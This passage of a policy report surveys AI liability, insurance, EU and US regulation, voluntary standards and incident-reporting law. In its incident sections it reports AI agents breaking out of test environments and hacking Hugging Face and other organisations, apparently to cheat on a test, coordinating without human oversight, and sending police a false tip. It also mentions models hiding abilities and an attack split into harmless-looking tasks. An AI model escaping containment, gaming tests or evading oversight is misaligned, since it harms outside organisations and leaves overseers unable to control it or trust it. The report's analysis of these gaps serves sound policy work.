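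American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on insurance for nuclear harm to third parties, sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and makes recommendations to the operators. A mutual insurer that covers other nuclear risks requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that carries out its own inspections. After one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the government regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs.

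Nuclear insurers have never done this work alone, though. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every commercial plant, and Trout says the constant threat of regulatory action is one reason the industry policed itself. The precedent therefore supports adding insurance to regulation more than replacing regulation with it, and Trout doesn't claim that insurance could fully replace regulation. Insurers would also find AI harder to inspect than reactors, because a developer may release several new models while a reactor barely changes.

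### When the model's provider has to pay

Many companies build their products on another company's model, so the law must decide which company pays for an accident. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one provider sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. Both the provider and the firms can spend money on making the model safer.

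If the law merely moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover the cost and everyone invests as much in safety as before.

New liability for the provider has two opposite effects. Each accident costs more, which is a reason to prevent it. But the business also becomes less profitable, so there is less to gain from investing in it. In Tsoy's equations, safety investment depends on

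(1 − *a* − *a*ₚ − *w*) × (*b* + *b*ₚ)

The first bracket is the margin on each sale. It is the most a customer would pay (1) minus the firm's own unavoidable costs (*a*), the part of the new liability that safety training can't reduce (*a*ₚ) and the cost of running the model (*w*). The second bracket contains the accident costs that training can reduce, both existing (*b*) and new (*b*ₚ).

Suppose the margin is 50 cents and the reducible accident cost is 1 cent, so their product is 50. If the new liability adds 5 cents of unavoidable cost and half a cent of reducible cost, the product becomes 45 × 1.5 = 67.5, and investment rises. If it instead adds 10 cents of unavoidable cost and a tenth of a cent of reducible cost, the product becomes 40 × 1.1 = 44, and investment falls.

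This suggests a drawback of strict liability, which makes even a careful company pay for accidents it couldn't have prevented. In the same model, a legal minimum level of safety reduces total investment only if it is so strict that companies leave the market. Tsoy excludes catastrophes and assumes the authorities enforce the minimum perfectly, so the result is more relevant to bad chatbot advice than to Weil's proposal.

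### The law in December 2026

The EU has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. From 9 December 2026, the new Product Liability Directive extends them to software, including AI. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to provide a security update while it still controls the software. Each country has to write the directive into its own law, and five days before the deadline Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament.

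The woman whose sepsis the triage software missed in 2028 could use these rules. She would have to prove that the software was defective and caused her injury, but not that the company was careless. A court could order the company to disclose evidence, and could presume a defect if the company refused or if the software failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury.

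The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault when the agent injures someone, but not when the agent loses a customer's money, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A job applicant who lost wages because a program wrongly rejected her couldn't claim compensation under the directive either.

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims prove claims based on fault. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, while a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak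 wants the new law to cover testing and development too. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that people and businesses lack full protection when large developers' experiments cause harm.

In the United States, claims against AI developers depend mostly on ordinary state law on negligence and defective products. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI is being sued over its agents' attacks and that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry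 out cyberattacks on their own.

In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) warns that strict liability could limit open-source development. A developer that publishes its weights can't control what others do with them, so it might have to pay for accidents it had no power to stop. Kahn also thinks strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' businesses, presumably because a developer that pays for its customers' mistakes would rather do the work itself.

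### Proof, insolvency and delay

The lawsuits against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, show how slowly liability can work. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother sued the company that October. In May 2025 a judge let her product liability claims proceed. In November the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits probably contributed to that change, but it came 21 months after the boy's death. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case didn't establish whether the chatbot was defective.

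Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 after several families had sued it, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Bankruptcy in the United States pauses most lawsuits against a company, and families with unpaid claims must compete with its other creditors. Compulsory insurance could protect such families if the policy covered the harm and was large enough to pay their claims.

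Victims cannot sue until they know who harmed them. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face attack, according to a Reuters report that Porcaro cites. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Kahn describes an Anthropic agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the authorities months later, apparently because it had only just found the incident in its old logs.

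Supply chains make proof even harder. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a hypothetical Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. A patient who follows bad advice from the chatbot can probably sue the local company, but it is legally unclear whether the American developer is also responsible.

### Why many authors want both

Preventive duties can supply victims with other evidence besides logs. An incident report shows when the company knew about a failure, and a court can compare the company's conduct with the promises in its published safety plan. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties therefore also weakens lawsuits. Until December 2027 at the earliest, no victim can ask a court to presume a defect because a company broke those duties.

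Liability covers failures that the rules missed. Tran argues that even sophisticated risk assessments can't reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in real use. Authors who want both rules and liability disagree about which should lead. Weil wants liability at the centre, while Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, to whom he was responding in 2024, see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

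Liability and incident reporting can also work against each other. An engineer who writes that an agent "nearly escaped" creates evidence for a future lawsuit, so a company's lawyers may prefer that nobody write it down. A legal duty to keep logs and report incidents removes that choice, although a company can still describe an incident vaguely. Lawmakers could also bar the use of AI safety reports in lawsuits for damages, as American law does with the conclusions of official air accident investigators. This might produce franker reports, but it would deprive victims of some of the evidence they need.

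## The case for existing law, disclosure and voluntary standards

Strict liability and compulsory insurance would need new laws too. Some critics of preventive duties think most new AI law is premature or aimed at the wrong target. In a working paper for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, Koonin describes the demand for mandatory testing and approval as a "regulatory impulse" and a predictable response to more capable models.

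These critics disagree about what to do instead. Some would leave AI to the regulators who already supervise hospitals, restaurants and roads. Some would require developers to disclose what they know about the risks, and would decide on stricter rules once there is evidence about which ones work. Others prefer voluntary standards, because experts can revise these faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

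### Regulators who already have the power

Restaurants in Britain and the EU must already give accurate information about allergens, whether it comes from a waiter or a chatbot. If a restaurant's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a dish contains no nuts and she falls ill, food inspectors can act without an AI law. American road-safety officials likewise used existing powers in 2021 to order companies to report crashes involving automated cars.

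Regulators who already know a field can also better judge the harm an AI failure would cause there. Health officials understand how dangerous a missed case of sepsis is, while a new AI regulator would have to learn about medicine, hiring and driving all at once. Existing laws can also outlast changes in technology. A law against giving false allergen information, for example, still applies when the technology changes.

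Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers can't and shouldn't do it alone. Her argument also allows for duties on frontier developers.

In 2023, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to review what they could do about AI under existing law. Bommasani and colleagues suggest continuing this approach. They want a system for reporting harm from AI, and they think existing regulators could address some of the risks it reveals without new AI-specific powers. Lawmakers could fill any gaps that a review found.

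The United Kingdom made this approach national policy in a 2023 white paper. The government set out five principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. It gave regulators no new powers to enforce them. Each regulator would apply the principles within its own area of law. If a British hospital used triage software, for example, the medicines regulator would oversee the software if it counted as a medical device, the data protection regulator would oversee the use of patients' records, and the equality regulator could look into discrimination against the elderly.

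A general-purpose model doesn't belong to any of these areas until someone puts it to use. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models, but it relies on developers for voluntary access. The government elected in 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. British lawmakers have started calling for AI regulation, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*.

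### Disclosure first, stricter rules later

The second group of critics thinks lawmakers don't yet know enough to write good rules. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see disclosure laws such as SB 53 as a partial way out, because these laws require developers to reveal evidence about risks, and that evidence can later inform lawmakers.

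Suppose a legislature is considering a compulsory test that would cost the industry $100 million a year. There is a 30% chance that the test works and prevents $500 million of harm a year; otherwise it prevents nothing. If the legislature requires the test now and keeps the rule for ten years, the expected net benefit is $500 million. If it spends the first year finding out whether the test works, and requires it only if it does, the expected net benefit is $1.08 billion (nine years × 30% × $400 million).

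The legislature would do slightly better, at $1.13 billion, by requiring the test immediately and repealing the rule after a year if it proved useless. The case for waiting therefore depends on bad rules being hard to repeal. It also depends on disclosure revealing whether the test works even if nobody is required to run it, and on evidence about last year's models still applying to this year's.

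Bommasani and colleagues argue from the history of the internet that early choices by engineers and policymakers can shape a technology for decades. This gives some reason to think early rules are hard to undo, but it doesn't simply favour delay, because they conclude from it that developers should assess risks early. They also don't think lawmakers must wait until people have been hurt, since they count modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence too.

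John Bailey argues for disclosure in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, and he thinks it also holds developers to their safety commitments.

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and let the state sue them if they didn't. The Carnegie Endowment found that later bills in California, New York and Michigan focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047.

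A duty to disclose is a preventive duty, so Bailey and supporters of the EU's approach disagree mainly about what else the law should require, and when. Ziosi and colleagues expect the law to require more eventually, writing that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to get better at evaluating models and to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

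Disclosure produces useful evidence only if someone can compare the results. If one developer tests whether novices can plan a biological attack with its model's help, and another tests whether its model can answer virology questions, nobody can tell from their reports which model is more dangerous. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, call for a standardised system for tracking AI's harms, with independent checks on the data. Getting companies to use the same measures would take either a stricter law or an unusually successful voluntary standard.

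### Standards that nobody has to follow

The best-known voluntary standard in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops standards but doesn't regulate AI companies, published it in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions: *govern*, *map*, *measure* and *manage*.

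Under NIST's framework, a company that sells triage software would first decide who is responsible for risk and who can stop a release (govern). It would then record who will use the software and whom it could harm, including frail elderly patients (map), and test how often it misses urgent cases in each group (measure). Finally, it would rank the risks, decide which to reduce and keep checking the software while it is in use (manage). Much of this resembles Article 9 of the EU AI Act, and the framework also lets the company decide how much risk to accept. But no inspector checks the work, and a company isn't fined for skipping a step.

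ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international bodies published in December 2023, provides for an outside check. A company that adopts it must set an AI policy, assess the risks and the effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping event logs, and the company must justify leaving any out. The company can then pay an auditor to certify that it meets the standard. Certificates usually last three years, with a check every year.

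Hospitals could refuse to buy from companies without a certificate, which would give companies a commercial reason to get one. However, the auditor certifies how a company manages its AI, not the software itself. The triage company could therefore hold a valid certificate even if its software recognised only 75% of urgent cases among the frail elderly, as long as the company had followed its own procedure for deciding that this was acceptable.

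Frontier developers have also written their own standards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. These typically take an "if-then" form. Anthropic's framework, for example, requires stronger security and filters if a model could substantially help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. In May 2025, although no law required it, Anthropic applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them.

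The main advantage of such standards is speed. NIST published extra guidance for generative AI 18 months after the original framework, without a vote in Congress. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and most of the duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. NIST could move faster partly because its guidance is voluntary, so companies had less reason to fight over the wording.

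Lawmakers can give a voluntary standard some legal force without making it mandatory. Texas's 2025 AI law, for example, gives a company a defence against some claims if it substantially complies with NIST's framework.

### Japan's law without fines

Japan has built its national AI policy around voluntary cooperation. Its AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, sets up a headquarters led by the prime minister to plan that policy. Companies have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act contains no fines. If an AI system violates people's rights, the government can investigate and give the company guidance or advice. Other laws still apply, so a company that misuses personal data can face penalties under Japan's privacy law.

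If the triage software kept missing sepsis in elderly patients, officials could use the Act to study the failure and warn other hospitals, but they would need medical device law to order the company to fix or withdraw the software. Japan's approach therefore relies on sector regulators almost as much as Britain's does. Official advice may still influence a company that needs the government's goodwill, though probably less so a foreign developer that has little business in Japan.

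### Promises that companies can withdraw

The main objection to voluntary standards is that a company can abandon them when they become burdensome. Anthropic's 2023 framework committed the company to pause training if it couldn't put the necessary protections in place. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, reasoning that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful rivals carried on.

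Supporters of voluntary standards can reply that a company should be free to revise a promise it made when it knew less, and that laws don't always last either. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it before it took effect. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the governor signed the replacement in May 2026, and it relies mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But Colorado's legislature had to vote on that change in public, whereas a company's managers can rewrite a voluntary policy by themselves.

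Disclosure laws offer a partial answer. Large developers in California must publish and explain any material change to their safety frameworks, which lets customers and lawmakers respond. But Anthropic announced the change to its framework publicly and still went ahead with it.

Anthropic's own reasoning also supports binding rules. If competition puts a company that pauses alone at too great a disadvantage, a law that also binds its rivals would reduce that disadvantage, at least among developers the law can reach.

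### Federal attempts to override state laws

Many American critics of preventive duties object most to having states write them. In testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer told Congress that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. He argued that companies selling nationwide would have to follow the strictest of these, so one or two large states would in effect make policy for everyone. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put New York's RAISE Act on its "AI Terrible Ten" list. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, Londono (2026) supports a federal framework only if it replaces what he calls a costly and confusing patchwork.

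Frontier developers face less variation among state laws than the number of bills suggests. Dunne (2026) writes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that the laws in California, New York and Illinois appear to be deliberately coordinated. All three also let developers meet certain state duties by following a substantially equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

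Congress can override state laws by statute, which lawyers call *pre-emption*. Hayden (2026) notes in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that two attempts to do this for AI had failed by April 2026. The first failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

The Trump administration has since tried other ways to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge these laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting parts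 of laws like Colorado's original Act.

None of these is a statute, and EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can pre-empt state law on their own. Colorado rewrote its Act before any court had ruled on challenges by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, so those challenges didn't test the administration's powers. Political pressure has been more effective. In Utah, a Republican legislator's frontier AI bill failed in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

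In the House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan have tried to combine federal duties with limits on the states. Their June 2026 draft proposed pre-empting state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later FRONTIER Act would require transparency, independent audits and incident reports, and would create an emergency power, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

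In return, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children, enforce their general laws and regulate companies that use AI.

In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would let states keep rules that are more protective than federal law. If Congress set a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor, but not under a single national standard. In *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says it thinks a weak federal law shouldn't override any state's frontier AI rules, and that even a strong one should displace them only in the specific areas it covers.

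Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which improves the prospects for a federal floor. But any bill needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Londono sees the threat of a veto as a chance to pass a light-touch law. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a floor nor a light-touch law, so the state laws remain in force.

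## Whether current laws cover the failures that occur

In July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. That summer, an Anthropic model also gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Both developers are large enough to face SB 53's strictest duties and had signed the EU's Code of Practice, so the incidents are a good test of what the reporting laws cover. California officials said that SB 53 didn't require a report of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI told the EU about the breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

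### What happened and how it came to light

OpenAI was internally testing two models' hacking skills. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*, the models broke out of the testing environment and accessed the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that developers share. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that they were apparently looking for information to help them cheat on the test. They also coordinated with each other on message boards without any human taking part.

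Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI then told the public and the EU's AI Office, published a technical report, and let METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigate. Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, says such voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

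One of Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Anthropic published its own account of the incident.

Other disclosures came later and less willingly. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent breached the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox, for which it later apologised. Google took nearly two months to reveal that a Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

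### Why the Hugging Face breach fell outside SB 53

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the Hugging Face breach didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The reason is clear from the four parts of the law's definition of a "critical safety incident".

The first limb, on stolen or altered model weights, requires death or bodily injury, and there are no reports that the breach hurt anyone.

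The second requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, which is one of the listed kinds of conduct, but the risk must also be of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The state evidently didn't take the view that a catastrophic risk had materialised on a small scale, though an official could argue that it had, because a model able to hack Hugging Face could do far worse.

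"Loss of control" describes the breach best, but a loss of control also counts only if it kills or injures someone. Whether the state learns of an escape therefore depends partly on what the agents attack.

The deception provision doesn't require an injury. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for evaluations that elicit deception might not apply. However, a model can leave a test environment without deceiving anyone, and a developer could easily conclude that any deception didn't materially increase the risk of catastrophe.

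The Anthropic model's attacks seem to fall outside the law for the same reasons. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition. Starting in January 2027, the New York and Illinois laws will shorten the deadline, but they won't close the gap because they use essentially the same definition.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says Governor Newsom should have signed his original bill, SB 1047. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was injured. One example was a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested. The Hugging Face breach might well have qualified, though OpenAI could have argued that it only revealed an existing risk.

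California has turned to other powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Such a lawsuit may deter carelessness, but the state can only sue over incidents it knows about.

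Fischer and Presta note that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts either. The federal computer crime law applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and intentional access is difficult to prove when an agent acted by itself. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits, but it is a form of self-regulation.

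### Why lawyers disagree about the EU's AI Act

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. He said that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one a company had put into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises his remarks and those of an unnamed Commission official who disagrees.

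The official said the Commission won't enforce the Act during the testing phase, but can enforce it if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for a law on escapes, but it doesn't prove that the AI Act covers them.

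The exemption doesn't extend to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI never intended to test its models on Hugging Face, so the definition doesn't clearly cover an agent's attack on the company, even though the attack happened in the real world.

More broadly, the Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run, long before release. If so, a model's escape during a test could be evidence that the company assessed the risk badly. On the same reading of the rules, the Commission said OpenAI should have reported an earlier escape, in May 2026, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

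Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He points out that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing something on the market. If those concepts limit the duties, the Act might never cover a model that its developer didn't release because it was too hard to control.

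Even if the Act covers testing, OpenAI had to report the breach only if it was a "serious incident". The attack didn't kill or injure anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure. According to Fischer and Presta, most of the reported attacks by escaped agents didn't expose personal data, so it would be hard to show a serious breach of fundamental rights. Serious harm to property seems to require damage to physical objects. They conclude that the definition arguably doesn't cover the Hugging Face attack.

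In the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch reach the opposite conclusion about this breach, but warn that companies may not have to report future incidents. The disagreement is probably about how much weight to give the Commission's non-binding guidelines, which count serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable. The guidelines would also be little help if an escaped agent caused large financial losses without breaking into anything.

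### The EU's inquiries

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers shortly after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had given the office documents voluntarily, but that it judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Euronews had reported the requests in October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

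Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin reports that the security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, not only to the two companies whose agents had escaped.

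As of early December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had hit EU-based organisations, which would strengthen its claim that the escapes affected the EU market. Fischer and Presta say the AI Office has already opened an investigation, but a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

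If the Commission opens proceedings, it could find that a company broke its duty to assess risks, even if the company had no duty to report the incident. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would still have to overcome the research exemption. If a company challenged the decision, the EU's courts would settle the question.

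Penalties alone might not prevent the next escape. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can respond by saying it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He wants regulators to clarify which precautions they could require, such as restricting a model's internet access until the company has dealt with the problem. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, thinks that the AI Office already has the legal powers it needs, but that it lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

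### What critics would change

GovAI makes seven recommendations in response to these incidents. Current laws meet few of them in full.

| GovAI's recommendation | EU rules for systemic-risk models | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Unclear in the Act; the Code leaves much to the developer's judgement | Only for some deception by a model |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Disputed | Internal use counts, but most incidents must still cause harm |
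| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | No; the Code requires the developer's own root-cause analysis | No |
| Require more reliable ways to identify whose agent was responsible | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | The Code requires companies to keep incident records for at least five years | No list of incident data |
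| Test "safe harbours" that encourage early, candid reports | No | Reports are exempt from public-records laws, but companies get no general protection from penalties |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | The Code requires details of corrective action and regular updates, but no routine sharing between companies | Anonymised annual summaries only |

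Near misses are the largest gap in current laws. If a safeguard stops an agent just before it reaches an outside system, the developer's competitors may have the same weakness in their systems, but no law requires anyone to warn them.

The Code of Practice defines near misses, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer has to act only if it has reasonable grounds to believe the event materially undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable. Even then, information about the event is more likely to reach the AI Office in an updated safety framework or Model Report than in an incident report. The developer that detects the problem also decides whether it is important enough to pass on.

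Investigators also need to know whose agent they are looking for. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its model was involved, and a reporting deadline can hardly start before the developer knows this. Agents could carry an identifier that a victim could trace, though an agent that had escaped its developer's control might be able to remove it.

Reliable logs are just as important. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after a week, it might never have learned that one of its agents had sent the police a false tip. The Code's five-year rule is useful only if the company has kept enough data to recognise an incident.

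If the law doesn't require a company to allow an independent investigation, the company can decide whether outsiders investigate and how much they see. OpenAI let METR investigate, but another developer could refuse. Even when an investigation is thorough, other developers may be slow to learn its lessons. New York doesn't have to publish its first annual summary until January 2028, so rival developers could wait a year to learn about a failure there in January 2027.

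### When no single agent is to blame

More than a thousand agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, but they all belonged to OpenAI, so it was clear which company should report it. The rules work less well when agents from several companies interact. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) gives the example of German petrol stations whose pricing algorithms reacted to one another and raised prices without any explicit agreement. Each algorithm may have worked as intended, in which case no provider would have had a malfunction to report.

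Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticise the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for being based on the assumption that one system causes one incident at one time. They describe a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which hackers gave Claude their operation as small tasks that each looked harmless. No single task would clearly have been a reportable incident. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to cover harm that builds up over many events, and to give users, researchers and whistleblowers a confidential way to report problems.

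The draft covers indirect causes, so it could apply to an agent that contributes to a death through another company's agent. Cases are harder when each company sees only a small part of the problem. Schwab and colleagues found that every reporting duty they examined requires one organisation to report on what it controls. None of the 20 jurisdictions they studied has created a body to combine the reports. Some financial regulators already require the firms they supervise to do something similar by grouping related incidents to identify common causes.

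### OpenAI's request and the risk of too many reports

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously lobbied against. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models for dangerous behaviour, such as hacking or reading secret files, during training and testing. It also wants tighter security rules at every stage of development. These changes would help companies notice escapes that they would otherwise fail to report, even under wider reporting rules.

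The request may also benefit OpenAI commercially. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The technology executive Darren Kimura pointed out that competitors may lack the resources to absorb such costs. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold could protect the smallest developers, but only if lawmakers also applied it to the new duties.

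Another objection to wider rules is that they could flood the authorities with reports. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real systems or people in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. At that rate, a developer that ran 1,000 similar tests a year would have to file 1,900 reports. If an official needed a day to read each one, that company's reports alone would occupy about nine officials. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, so the rate in ordinary tests is probably much lower. Even so, officials could miss an important report among hundreds of trivial ones.

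A broader definition could make this worse by encouraging companies to report anything that might count, just to be safe. Writing these reports would also take time that developers could spend fixing the problems.

Lawmakers could reduce the number of reports without limiting them to incidents in which someone is hurt. For example, they could require an urgent report whenever an agent enters an outside organisation's systems without permission, and a quarterly summary of attempts that safeguards stopped. The urgent rule would have covered the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google incidents and left out most misbehaviour that stays inside a test. It would still miss some dangerous events, such as a model hiding its abilities from its developer, so it would have to supplement the existing rule on deception.

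Deciding whether reporting should protect companies from penalties is more difficult. India's AI guidelines propose a national incident database that companies could report to without being penalized, which might encourage them to be honest about near misses. But if the same protection applied after an agent had caused serious harm, a company might use an early report to avoid punishment for carelessness. GovAI proposes starting with a pilot.

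### Where no such duty exists

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) states that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and, from 2027, New York required reports of AI incidents, and that no other jurisdiction even encouraged voluntary ones. Illinois now requires reports too, and the laws of other countries show that the paper's claim is too broad.

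Vietnam's AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, is the clearest counterexample. It requires developers and providers to notify the authorities of serious incidents and to fix, suspend or withdraw the system. Deployers and users must also record and report incidents. Unlike the American state laws, the law also covers less capable models. Systems already in use when it took effect have at least a year to comply.

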